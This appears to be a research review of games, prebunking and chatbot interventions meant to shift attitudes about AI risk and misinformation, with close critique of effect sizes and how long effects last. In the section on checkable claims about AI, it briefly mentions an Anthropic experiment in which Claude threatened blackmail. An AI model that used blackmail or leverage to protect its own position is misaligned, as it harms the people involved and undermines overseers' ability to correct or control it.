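An evaluation could test for this by asking players whether a company that slows down alone is likely to fall behind, and how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The game can reasonably teach the first point, but it offers no new evidence on the second. If players' estimates of extinction risk rose sharply, the game would be persuading them merely by stipulating the risk. Designers could reduce the problem by letting players set the chance of disaster themselves and replay the race at 1% and at 50%.

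### Games about biased and unreliable AI

Games about the ordinary failures of AI are less open to this objection, because those failures have already happened. *Exploring algorithmic bias through games* (Li, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, describes *Echoes of Algorithm*, a game whose story resembles that of Amazon's abandoned recruitment system, which had learned to mark down women's applications. The player is a journalist investigating why a company keeps rejecting a well-qualified woman. The personnel manager, an engineer and the chief executive each provide clues, but the chief executive admits nothing until the player presents the right evidence.

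*Designing Transformational Games to Support Socio-ethical Reasoning about Generative AI* (Solyst, Nakigozi and colleagues, 2026) presents two games built around an image generator. In *Diversity Duel*, two pairs of players receive an occupation, such as "construction workers", and compete to produce the more diverse picture. They may use six words in the first round, five in the second and four in the third, and they cannot write "diverse". As the word limit falls, players see more of what the generator draws when nobody specifies a person's race or gender. In *Secret Agent*, four players write a prompt together, two words at a time, while one of them secretly tries to make the picture less diverse. The others then discuss the wording and vote on who did it.

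*Teaching the Importance of Critically Reviewing the Output of Generative AI* (Farzad, 2025), a bachelor's thesis also from Leiden, describes a third game, *Doolhof* (Dutch for "maze"), which deals with false answers. Pupils solved puzzles with the help of a robot companion that was sometimes wrong, and they could check its answers against a handbook.

| Game | Participants | When researchers asked | Main result |
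|---|---|---|---|
| *Echoes of Algorithm* (Li) | 42 university students | Before and after | Awareness that AI can be unfair rose from 3.40 to 3.83 on a five-point scale |
| *Diversity Duel* (Solyst and colleagues) | 16 girls aged 13–18 | Before and after | The number who called stereotyped pictures "good" fell from 10 to 5 |
| *Secret Agent* (Solyst and colleagues) | The same 16 girls | Before and after | The number who disagreed that "Bias in AI is not harmful" rose from 7 to 13 |
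| *Doolhof* (Farzad) | 17 pupils aged 16–17 | After only | Pupils said that checking AI's answers matters, but only half did so in test scenarios |

None of these studies had a control group or questioned participants again weeks later. The rise in Li's study is about 0.5 SD, twice the average effect of narrative games on attitudes, but part of it may be a demand effect. Twelve of the 61 people who responded to the survey did not complete it, and they may have liked the game less than the others.

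One of the clearest shifts was in trust. The share of students who disagreed that they trusted algorithms more than humans because humans are more biased rose from 36% before playing to 67% afterwards. The whole game was about a biased algorithm, so many students may have answered with that case in mind. A follow-up about AI in another setting would show whether the shift extended beyond that case.

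Li also found that knowledge scores rose from 3.72 to 4.01. Students rated statements such as whether they knew what "systemic bias" means, so the scores measure how much they felt they knew. After the game, about 84% correctly identified an example of bias in hiring, but they had not answered this question beforehand.

The results from *Diversity Duel* and *Secret Agent* come from a five-day summer workshop on AI, so lessons and discussion may have contributed to them. The girls also judged pictures of doctors and nurses before *Diversity Duel*, but pictures of executives and their assistants after it. The girls' written explanations are more persuasive than the counts. One girl at first approved of the pictures because they looked "pretty real", and later noticed that the generator had drawn only one gender for each job.

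Solyst and colleagues wanted players of *Secret Agent* to understand that an AI system needs some kinds of bias to work and that only some kinds do harm, but their questionnaire could not detect this understanding. They asked whether bias is harmless, and a girl who decided that all bias is harmful would have given the same improved answer as one who had grasped the distinction. In the discussion afterwards, one player did call bias harmful "in any way".

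The *Doolhof* result shows that people's actions can differ widely from their stated attitudes. Pupils had just spent 25 minutes with an unreliable robot and agreed that checking matters, yet half of them did not check when a scenario called for it. There was no comparison group, so it is unknown whether the game increased the share who did check.

### What praise from players is worth

Good reviews of a game may be weak evidence that it changed players' minds. The developer of *Mineralis* spent a year on the game, which was intended to lead players to the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It came out on the games platform Steam, and reviewers praised its depth. In ten follow-up interviews with the developer, none of the reviewers said the game had changed their behaviour or thinking.

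Ten interviews cannot rule out a modest effect. If the game had changed the views of a quarter of all reviewers, a sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time. People are also bad at noticing when their own opinions shift. Still, these players had engaged with *Mineralis* enough to review it, and they did not even have to accept anything frightening to agree with its message. Other players say commercial games have lastingly changed what they care about, but they are recalling a few favourites among the many games they have played.

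### The missing trial

A brief search in late 2026 found no randomised trial of a game about catastrophic AI risk, though it may have missed one. The closest match was *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which studied how people play. The closing survey had questions about why participants had chosen SAFE or UNSAFE, what they had expected of their opponent and whether they knew any game theory, but none about their views on AI.

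Any figure for the effect of a game about AI risk is extrapolated from narrative games on other subjects or from exercises such as the As-If Machine, and its actual effect could be larger or smaller than theirs.

The missing experiment would not be hard to build, because a designer can change one rule of a game and keep the rest. Researchers could randomly assign some players to the original version of *The Choice Before Us* and others to a version in which the laboratory grows without a rival or any danger of disaster. Both groups would click the same buttons and read about AI for the same length of time, so a difference in their attitudes weeks later would come from the argument expressed in the rules.

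## Prebunking games and their use on a disputed question

Prebunking games are designed to help players resist dishonest persuasion. Researchers have tested them on tens of thousands of people, far more often than they have tested games meant to persuade players about AI catastrophe. They have mainly found that players trust misleading posts less after playing. Researchers disagree about whether players have learned to recognise such posts or have become more suspicious of everything. Prebunking is also harder to apply to AI risk, because experts disagree about which claims are misleading.

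### From a weak argument to resistance

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people can become resistant to persuasion, much as a vaccine makes them resistant to a virus. His early experiments dealt with beliefs that nearly everyone shares and few have had to defend. He found that people who had already met a weak argument against such a belief held on to it better under a strong attack than people who had read only arguments in its favour.

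For example, an inoculation to protect the belief that people should brush their teeth every day starts with a warning that someone will try to argue you out of it, which gives you a reason to prepare (psychologists call this "threat"). You then see a weakened example of the attack, such as a one-line claim that brushing wears away enamel, and a rebuttal explaining that some toothpastes are abrasive but regular brushing still protects the teeth. If you later read a long and confident article against brushing, you already have an answer.

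*Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) cites a meta-analysis in which inoculation had an average effect of 0.43 SD. It also describes two developments that made inoculation suitable for games. First, participants can work out the rebuttal themselves instead of reading it, which may make the inoculation last longer. Second, an inoculation can target a technique, such as inventing a conspiracy, instead of a single claim. This is useful because the same techniques keep being used to make new false claims.

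### Playing the manipulator

In the 15-minute game *Bad News*, the player learns misinformation techniques by using them. The player sets up a fake news site and tries to gain as many followers as possible while staying credible. Two meters track followers and credibility. At each step the player picks from a few options, such as which of several false stories to post, and the meters change accordingly. The player loses if credibility falls to zero.

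To win, the player has to use six techniques, earning a badge for each: impersonating people through fake accounts, using emotional language, driving groups further apart, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents, and trolling (baiting people into an angry reaction). The false posts are the weakened examples, and players are supposed to come up with the rebuttals as they see how each trick works. *Go Viral!*, a similar five-minute game about COVID-19, covers fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories.

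Roozenbeek and colleagues asked 1,216 players of *Bad News* to rate the reliability of nine social media posts before and after the game. The average rating of seven misleading posts fell from 2.58 to 2.22 on a seven-point scale, an effect of 0.37 SD. The rating of two genuine headlines also fell, from 5.35 to 5.18, or 0.10 SD. Another 972 players judged false headlines that used none of the six manipulation techniques the game teaches. The effect on those was only 0.10 SD, so knowing the techniques evidently gives little protection against false claims that don't use them. Neither experiment had a control group, and the participants had all chosen to play.

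### Better judgement or more suspicion

Suppose researchers show players a mixture of true and false items and ask them to call each one true or false. Let H be the share of false items that players call false, and F the share of true items that they wrongly call false. Signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, combines these two shares into separate measures of discrimination and response bias:

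d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discrimination, d′, is the ability to tell false items from true ones, and is 0 for someone who guesses. Response bias, c, is the general tendency to favor one answer, and is 0 for someone who favors neither and negative for someone inclined to call items false.

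The table compares a player before a game with two possible results afterwards.

| | Before | After, more suspicious | After, better at spotting fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False items called false (H) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True items called false (F) | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.37 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.00 | −0.32 | −0.16 |

Both players catch ten more fakes in every hundred, so both would look like successes in a study that showed them only fakes. But the suspicious player also rejects 12 more true items in every hundred and is no better at telling true items from fakes. The harm grows when most of what people read is true. If 100 out of 1,000 items are false, the suspicious player catches 10 more fakes and wrongly rejects 108 more true items.

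In the last column, the player judges true items exactly as before, but c still changes because the player now calls more items false overall. A change in response bias is therefore not a sign of harm by itself, and it is necessary to check whether d′ has also risen.

### Why two analyses disagree

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied this reasoning to five published studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. Participants had rated items on seven-point scales, which give more information than true-or-false answers. The researchers treated each point on the scale as the dividing line between "true" and "false", plotted the share of true items rated "true" against the share of false items rated "true", and measured the area under the resulting curve. This area is the probability that a person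 trusts a randomly chosen true item more than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

They measured response bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where a higher number means a stronger tendency to call items false. The table shows some of their results.

| Group | People | Discrimination (area), before → after | Tendency to call items false, before → after |
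|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News* players, 2019 survey | 13,564 | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → 0.04 |
| *Bad News* players, 2020 experiment | 96 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| Control group, 2020 experiment | 102 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| *Go Viral!* players, 2021 experiment | 151 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.21 |
| Control group, 2021 experiment | 235 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

Players became clearly more inclined to call items false, but their ability to tell true items from false ones barely changed. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games do not improve this ability when the true and false items are comparable, and may do harm by increasing distrust of accurate news.

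*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion from 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved participants' ability to tell reliable information from misinformation, without making them more suspicious in general.

Small samples may explain part of the disagreement. In the 2023 reanalysis, the area rose in seven of the eight groups of players and stayed the same in the other, with an average gain of about 0.02. It hardly changed on average in the five control groups. Several groups had fewer than 100 people, too few to detect such a small gain reliably. Combining 33 experiments can make clear a gain that looks negligible or insignificant in individual studies, though the gain is still small.

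The results on response bias are harder to reconcile. Simchon and colleagues included videos and many more experiments, and some of these may have made people less suspicious than the early games did. The choice of items also matters. In the 2019 survey, the researchers wrote the three false items themselves and took the two true ones from major news events. If invented items show obvious signs of manipulation, players can get better at spotting them without getting better at judging real news.

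Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments came from the research group that promotes inoculation. If they share a flaw, such as unrealistic items, adding more of them does not make the evidence stronger. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had not run the original studies, but they too relied on that group's data. As contrary evidence, Stafford cites a 2024 study by four researchers and Hoes, who also ran the headline experiments on existential risk. They collected their own data, but they tested fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, not inoculation. These made people more sceptical of true information as well as false. That is a reason to check prebunking games for the same side effect, but it is not evidence that the games have it.

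Prebunking games therefore probably make players slightly better at telling misleading posts from reliable ones, at least for the kinds of post their designers had in mind. Whether the games also increase distrust seems to depend on the game and the test. A new experiment by an independent group using realistic items would help settle this more than another analysis of the existing data.

### Telling players when they are wrong

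Players of *Bad News* practise deceiving people but not recognising honest news. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) tested whether a short exercise at the end of the game could fix this. In their first experiment, 191 people played the game and then rated the reliability of 12 posts. After each rating, half of them learned whether they had been right and which deceptive technique, if any, the post used.

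A week later, after adjusting for ratings before the game, players who had received feedback rated misinformation as 0.56 SD less reliable than other players did, and real news as 1.03 SD more reliable. A second experiment, with more than 300 people in Britain, found smaller effects when players were told only whether an answer was right: 0.35 SD for misinformation and 0.47 SD for real news. In both experiments, the effect was larger for real news than for misinformation.

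These effects are large partly because the exercise closely resembles the test. The test also contained only three genuine posts. In the first experiment, players received praise only for ratings near the ends of the scale, which may have taught them to give more extreme answers. Everyone in both experiments played *Bad News*, so nobody knows whether the exercise would have worked just as well without the game.

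Leder and colleagues also collected ratings from people who played *Bad News* and the similar game *Harmony Square* online. Without feedback, players of both games came to trust both real news and misinformation less. With feedback, they became better at recognising real news. A player who called a genuine headline misleading saw a reminder that "sometimes a headline is just a headline". The researchers compared different periods instead of assigning players at random, but the result is consistent with the two experiments. A prebunking game should include true items and tell players when they wrongly reject one.

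### What players of a vaccine game learned

*Bad Vaxx* is a game about vaccine misinformation with four characters who each represent a technique. Ann McDotal tells emotional stories, for instance, and Dr. Forge is a fake expert. In one version the player is the characters' apprentice, and in the other the player tries to stop them. Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested both versions in 2020 and 2021 in three randomised experiments with 2,326 Americans (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*, 2025).

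Compared with the control group, players of both versions became better at telling manipulative posts from other posts, by 0.31 SD if they fought the characters and 0.16 SD if they helped them. Neither version significantly changed ratings of non-manipulative posts. Playing the villain was unnecessary in these experiments and may have been a disadvantage, although designers had some reason to expect it to work better, since discomfort at one's own tricks might provide the threat that inoculation needs.

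In the third experiment, Appel and colleagues also tested what players had learned, using 16 headlines they wrote to vary separately in whether they were true and whether they were manipulative. Players correctly identified the manipulation technique, or the absence of one, 53% of the time, compared with 47% in the control group. They were not significantly better at judging whether a headline was true. This is reasonable because manipulative headlines are not always false and false headlines are not always manipulative, so getting better at spotting manipulation is not evidence that players can spot falsehoods.

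### An article or a conversation

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) compared prebunking articles with chatbot conversations that contained the same information, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for both. In the two weeks before the US presidential election of November 2024, the researchers recruited 5,432 registered voters and assigned each a rumour about either non-citizens voting or dead people on the electoral roll. About nine in ten talked to the chatbot, which introduced the claims, rebutted them, asked for a reaction and answered questions. The rest read articles.

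The control group read or talked about other voting matters, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two real articles that promoted the rumour. They answered questions straight away, and 4,385 of them answered again between 11 and 15 November, after the election. The table shows the difference between the prebunked voters and the control group.

| Outcome, scale from 0 to 10 | Straight afterwards | After the election |
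|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumour they had discussed | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in the other rumour | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Trust in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (not significant) |

The first effect is about 0.1 SD if the answers had a standard deviation of 3 points, which is plausible for such a scale. It was smaller but still visible after the election. The effect on trust in the count was no longer visible, partly because the election itself changed trust far more. Republicans in particular became more confident after their candidate won.

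Belief in the rumour that voters had not discussed also fell, which Linegar and colleagues see as a sign of broader resistance. But they did not ask about any true reports of problems with elections. Voters may have learned to recognise weak evidence or become readier to dismiss any allegation of fraud. Without true items, the experiment cannot measure F, so it cannot separate discrimination from response bias.

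Linegar and colleagues predicted that the chatbot would have a stronger effect than the article, but it did not. In a simple analysis, belief in the discussed rumour fell by 0.66 points among article readers and by 0.29 among chatbot users. After the election, the figures were 0.48 and 0.16. Neither difference was statistically significant, because the article groups had only 624 people. Using the chatbot took more effort than reading the article, and its effect may have been smaller partly because 31% of the people assigned to it sent fewer than three messages.

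In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that played someone who believed a misconception, such as that brushing harms teeth, and urged participants to find evidence against it themselves. Each of the 61 participants covered four subjects. They prepared for one by talking to the chatbot, one by reading an essay and one by writing an essay, and did not prepare for the fourth. For each subject, they then read a persuasive but misleading article and rated how certain they were of the truth on a 15-point scale.

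Certainty fell by 0.5 points with chatbot preparation, 1.6 with writing, 1.8 with reading and 2.2 with no preparation. The chatbot's advantage is less reliable than it looks from these averages. The overall test found no significant difference between the four conditions, although the chatbot did beat no preparation in a direct comparison. Some subjects also made more difference than any preparation did, as the articles reduced certainty about exercise far more than certainty about dental hygiene. When Szabó and colleagues allowed for differences between people and subjects, the chatbot's advantage over no preparation shrank to 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

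Neither experiment shows that a conversation protects people better than a short text. Conversation may also carry a risk, because a chatbot that argues for a false claim can be too persuasive. One participant said they lost "a little confidence" in their belief.

### Who marks the answers on AI risk

Researchers can measure how well prebunking works against election rumours because they can check whether a rumour is true. No one knows the answers to the largest questions about AI. Some experts think advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction and others think it poses no such danger, and researchers cannot fairly mark either opinion as false in a test.

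The sign of d′ can depend on which messages the designer believes are false. Suppose that after a game, players call 80% of warnings about extinction and 42% of reassurances misleading. A designer who believes the warnings are false sets H at 0.80 and F at 0.42, and reports a d′ of 1.04. A designer who believes the reassurances are false swaps the two numbers and reports −1.04 from the same answers.

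Designers could try to avoid the problem by teaching manipulation techniques instead of rebutting claims. This is fairer in principle, since both sides can use the same techniques. But a designer still chooses the examples, and each side could use either approach for its own purposes.

| | A group that thinks extinction is a serious risk | A group that thinks the risk is exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
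| Teaching techniques | Shows companies discrediting their critics as cranks | Shows campaigners using frightening stories and hinting at a cover-up |
| Rebutting claims | Answers "We can always turn an AI off" | Answers "A superhuman AI would inevitably seek power" |

Teaching people to spot manipulation techniques can also make them distrust honest messages that use the same techniques. *Bad Vaxx* teaches players to be wary of emotional stories, but Ward and Noetel found that a story about a single victim is one of the better ways to raise concern about AI. A player trained to distrust such stories might dismiss a true account of someone misidentified by facial recognition. Similarly, a warning about conspiracy theories could lead people to ignore an employee who reports a real danger at an AI company.

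Rebutting the other side's claims has a more obvious drawback, because a designer can influence the result by choosing which side's claims to rebut. In the AI Impacts poll, people tended to lower their estimates of the risk when objections accompanied the argument. Inoculation can also protect a belief whether or not it is true. A campaign could use it to help people who already worry about extinction resist an industry's reassurances, and a company could use it to help its customers resist the campaign's warnings.

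In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), Spearing and colleagues tested an inoculation that discredited AI-generated text as a source. It lowered people's general trust in such text but did not significantly reduce the influence of the misleading article they read. Making people wary of a whole category, whether AI-generated text or news about AI, is no substitute for showing them what is wrong with a particular item.

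Prebunking is easier to justify for claims about AI that people can check. For example, a post would be false if it said that Claude had blackmailed a real executive, or if it denied that Claude had threatened blackmail in Anthropic's experiment. A game could also cover invented quotations, faked videos, and false statements about what a law requires or what a survey of experts found. Players would be better prepared to follow the argument about extinction, though the game would not teach them how likely it is.

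Such a game would need four kinds of item: alarming and true, alarming and false, reassuring and true, and reassuring and false. Researchers could then calculate d′ separately for alarming and reassuring items. If players improved only on the alarming ones, the game would have made them better at catching exaggerated warnings but no better at catching false reassurance. If players called more of the alarming items false, whether or not the items were true, the game would have made them complacent. An average over all the items could hide both results.

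## How long the effects last

A change in attitude is useful to a campaign only if it lasts until people vote, write to a legislator or argue with a friend. Most experiments on AI-risk messages ended minutes after participants read the message, so the best evidence on how quickly effects fade comes from studies of other topics. In those studies, effects shrank by between a fifth and about two-thirds within a month.

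### Why an effect fades

The simplest explanation for why the effects fade is that people forget what they learned. Someone who plays a game about a race between AI laboratories may learn why a company is reluctant to slow down alone. If they forget the reasoning, they can't use it when they later hear that competition will make AI safer. People forget quickly at first and then more slowly, so if forgetting is the cause, the effect should drop steeply and then level off. People who remember more should also keep more of the effect, and a reminder of the content should restore it.

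Players may also lose motivation, so that they still remember the argument but no longer care enough to apply it. The effect could then disappear, and a new warning could restore it without repeating any of the content.

A third possibility is that new messages replace the old one. How fast the effect fades would then depend on what people hear in the meantime, so it should fade faster for a subject that is always in the news than for an obscure one.

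News can also shrink a game's measured effect even if no player becomes less worried. Suppose worry averages 6.5 out of 10 among players after a game and 6.0 in the control group. If an alarming story then raises both averages to 7.0, the measured effect falls from 0.5 to zero. Worry about AI rose in 2026, so some effects may have disappeared because control groups became as worried as the players.

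### Two patterns that look alike

Suppose a game raises concern by 0.20 SD. If the effect fades steadily and halves every two weeks, then

effect after t weeks = 0.20 × (½)^(t/2).

Alternatively, half the effect may disappear within days while the other half remains. This could happen if some players change their opinions permanently and others are only briefly alarmed.

| Weeks after playing | Steady fade | Fall to a lasting floor |
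|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 SD | 0.20 SD |
| 2 | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD |
| 4 | 0.05 SD | 0.10 SD |
| 8 | 0.01 SD | 0.10 SD |
| 26 | 0.00 SD | 0.10 SD |

Researchers who measured the effect only once, after two weeks, would find 0.10 SD under either pattern. Measuring only at week four could also leave the pattern unclear, because 0.10 SD at that point would also fit an effect that fades steadily, halving every four weeks. Researchers need at least two follow-ups and about 6,300 people per group to reliably tell an effect of 0.05 SD from one of 0.10 SD.

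Over a year, the second pattern produces about nine times as much cumulative extra concern as the first. A campaign would have to reach people just before a vote under the first pattern, but could start months earlier under the second.

### Text, game and video compared

The most thorough study of how effects fade is *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025), which reports five preregistered experiments on prebunking with 11,759 Americans.

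The first tested a text about the scientific consensus on climate change. Participants later saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree, and estimated what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing global warming. Among people who had not read the text, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. Among people who had just read the text, the average estimate rose from 85% to 92%.

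The second experiment tested the game *Bad News* by asking people how reliable they found misleading posts. The other three tested a short video about emotionally manipulative language. Participants rated how manipulative posts were, which showed how well they could tell manipulative posts from neutral versions of the same stories. A 30-second version of the video worked as well as one lasting almost two minutes.

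The table shows the difference from the control group. The video figures come from the fifth experiment, in which all participants watched a second video after nine days. The figure without a booster is for participants whose second video was unrelated to manipulation.

| Intervention | Straight afterwards | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 SD | 0.38 SD | 0.28 SD | 0.48 SD |
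| *Bad News* | 0.78 SD | 0.24 SD (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 SD | Not measured | 0.23 SD | 0.25 to 0.44 SD |

The text lost about half its effect in eight days. If it had kept fading at the same percentage rate, only about 0.07 SD would have remained after 29 days, so the fading apparently slowed, as the forgetting explanation predicts. But even three measurements are not enough to establish the shape of the curve. Given sampling error, the effect after eight days could have been as high as 0.56 SD. Fading to that level and continuing at the same percentage rate would have left 0.27 SD after 29 days, almost exactly what Maertens and colleagues found.

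The game had the largest effect at first, but that effect seems to have faded fastest. The comparison is not a fair test of playing against reading. The text covered one fact and participants were tested on that fact, whereas *Bad News* teaches six techniques that players must recognise in unfamiliar posts. Maertens and colleagues think specific content is easier to remember. They also cite an earlier study in which both formats taught techniques and the text's effect faded faster than the game's.

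The game experiment was also the smallest, with about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220. After nine days, the game's effect could have been anywhere from zero to 0.50 SD, a range that includes the effect of the text, so the experiment doesn't show that the game's effect had disappeared.

The video's effect lasted less consistently than the table suggests. In the earlier video experiments, it was no longer significant within two weeks. The fifth experiment tested everyone immediately after the first video, and Maertens and colleagues suspect that answering the questions helped people remember what they had learned, which would have prolonged the effect. To avoid this, the text experiment used different people for each follow-up, so that nobody answered the test questions twice after reading.

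Many participants dropped out. The text experiment lost 24% of them by the ten-day survey and 48% by the thirty-day survey, and the game experiment lost 33% and 47%. Among the video experiments, the third lost 36% at two weeks, the fourth between 24% and 40% depending on the follow-up, and the fifth 60% by the end. Dropout rates differed by less than ten percentage points between groups, which limits the bias in the comparisons. The people who stayed were still unusual, with an average age of 53 in the fifth experiment compared with 46 in the other two video experiments, even though all three recruited from the same panel to match the ages of the US population.

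### Reminding people or alarming them

Maertens and colleagues used boosters in the fifth experiment to test the first two explanations against each other. One group watched a video that used emotional music and warned of online manipulation but did not explain how it works. A second group watched a video that repeated the explanation without the music or the warning. A third watched the original video again, and a fourth watched something unrelated.

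The second column below shows how much better each group was than the control group at spotting manipulation after 29 days. The last two columns compare each booster with the unrelated video.

| Second video | Effect after 29 days | Gain in memory | Gain in motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.23 SD | – | – |
| Warning only | 0.26 SD | 0.10 SD (not significant) | 0.02 SD (not significant) |
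| Explanation only | 0.44 SD | 0.27 SD | 0.12 SD (not significant) |
| Original video again | 0.25 SD | 0.33 SD | 0.06 SD (not significant) |

The explanation worked best and the warning hardly helped, which supports the view that the effect fades mainly because people forget the intervention. Across the five experiments, people's scores on a quiz about the intervention best predicted how well they resisted misinformation. Motivation mattered less and seemed to help partly by improving memory.

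The evidence that remembering the lesson makes the effects last is weaker than it first appears. The warning did not increase people's motivation, so the experiment could not show whether more motivation would have helped. Watching the original video again improved memory at least as much as the explanation did, but it helped people spot manipulation little more than the unrelated video did. Similarly, a five-minute booster version of *Bad News* left players remembering 0.54 SD more than those who had played only once, but it had no significant effect on their judgement of misleading posts after 29 days. People who score well on the memory quiz may also simply be more attentive, which could make them better at judging posts whether or not they remember the lesson.

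After 29 days, the climate text had an effect of 0.28 SD on people who read it once and 0.48 SD on people who read it twice. The difference was not quite significant, and part of it may be due to timing, since those who read the text twice had last seen it about three weeks earlier rather than four.

A reminder sent after an AI-risk game should probably go over the substance again. There is better evidence for an email that explains again why a laboratory may fear being the only one to slow down than for one that only says AI is dangerous. However, these experiments tested whether people could apply a lesson, and an attitude may outlast the memory of its reasons. A player can still distrust AI companies long after forgetting the plot that caused the distrust. None of the five experiments varied what people heard between surveys, so they do not show how much new messages speed up the fading.

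### A 19-second video on Instagram

The longest-lasting effect was found outside the laboratory. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) describes a 19-second video advertisement that reached 375,597 Instagram users aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom in February 2025. The video warned about emotional manipulation, using the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". Google's Jigsaw unit funded the study.

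Between one and ten days later, users saw another invented headline and had to choose whether it used fearmongering or a false dilemma. There were 806 answers, half from viewers of the video and half from a control group. About 60% of the viewers correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38% of the control group, an advantage of 21 percentage points. Five months later the figures were 66% and 44%, so the advantage had not shrunk.

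The makeup of the quiz sample matters more than its size. Instagram does not let advertisers assign users at random, so van der Linden and colleagues reserved people born in April, July or October for the control group. This is a good substitute for random assignment because birth month should be unrelated to skill at spotting manipulation. But in the treatment group, they quizzed only people who had watched at least half the video, about 12% of those it reached. The control group had no such filter, so it included many people who would have scrolled past the video.

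People who watched the video about manipulation were probably more interested in the subject and may already have been better at the quiz. They were also more responsive, answering the quiz 0.85% of the times it appeared, compared with 0.34% in the control group, and they were about three times as likely to click a link to learn more. Instagram's software adds to the problem by showing advertisements to the users it predicts will respond.

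This kind of selection could also explain why the effect seemed to last. People usually forget some of what they learn, but a difference between two kinds of people can easily stay the same for five months. The later quiz drew 244 answers from viewers and 432 from the control group, probably mostly from different individuals in the same two pools as before. Both groups scored 6 or 7 points higher than they had the first time, although the campaign had given neither any further training.

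The video may well have taught people something. In an earlier randomised campaign on YouTube, similar videos improved correct answers by about 5% to 10% within a day. The Instagram advantage is much larger despite the longer delay, so selection probably explains much of it. The quiz also included no honest headline, so viewers who had learned to call everything fearmongering would have scored perfectly.

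The average effect on everyone the campaign reached is even smaller. If the video improved answers by 21 points among the 12% who watched at least half of it and did nothing for the rest, the average gain is about 2.5 points. Quizzing all the intended viewers would have tested this fairly, but detecting so small a gain would have required several thousand answers per group. The campaign was cheap, costing roughly $7,300 at $8.25 per thousand showings, or 16 cents for each person who watched at least half.

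### Whether stories grow stronger with time

The effects of stories might fade faster than those of factual messages, because absorbed readers think less about the arguments, or last longer, because readers keep thinking about the characters. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies that compared a single story with a non-narrative message and questioned people again 1 to 180 days later. Stories were more persuasive by 0.14 SD at first and by 0.16 SD later. The later advantage was 0.19 SD for attitudes and 0.15 SD for behaviour, but stories had no significant advantage for beliefs at either time.

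These figures measure the gap between two kinds of message, so we can learn little from them about how much of either effect lasted. Suppose a story starts with an effect of 0.34 SD and an article with 0.20 SD. If both effects halve, the gap also halves, from 0.14 to 0.07 SD. A constant gap means that both messages lost the same amount, or that neither lost much. The later estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a gap of 0.07 SD.

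One check by Oschatz and Marker suggests that the advantage of stories fades. They tested whether it depended on the length of the delay and found a coefficient of −0.002, which they call close to zero. But they measured the delay in days, and if the coefficient is per day, a delay of 60 days would cut the advantage by 0.12 SD, which is most of it. Nearly all the studies concerned health, so applying the results to AI is a guess.

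A story may persuade people more after two weeks than it did at first, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that readers initially discount a claim because it comes from fiction. Later they remember the claim but forget its source, so they stop discounting it. A player who is told in a game that AI companies hide failed safety tests could similarly forget the source and come to believe the claim.

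*Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) tested whether a story's effect on beliefs lasts, using 81 people at the University of Cologne. Most read a 19-page story about a kidnapping in which the characters make 16 factual claims, half of them false, such as the claim that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. The others read an unrelated story. Half of the participants rated the claims immediately and the other half two weeks later, and nobody dropped out. On a nine-point scale, the false claims shifted beliefs in the wrong direction by 0.34 points immediately and by 0.61 points after two weeks.

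The evidence that the effect grew is weaker than the averages suggest. Only 29 readers of the kidnapping story answered at each time. The significant result was for the gap between false and true claims, and about a third of the growth in that gap came from readers becoming more accurate about the true claims. The increase for the false claims alone was 0.27 points with a standard error of about 0.18, so chance could easily have produced it. Appel and Richter acknowledge that they did not test whether readers had discounted the story because it was fiction.

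Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues showed in 1988 that sleeper effects are hard to reproduce and appear reliably only under particular conditions. They also distinguish a real increase in persuasion over time from a "relative" sleeper effect, in which a message from a trusted source loses influence until it is no more persuasive than one from a doubtful source, without anyone becoming more persuaded.

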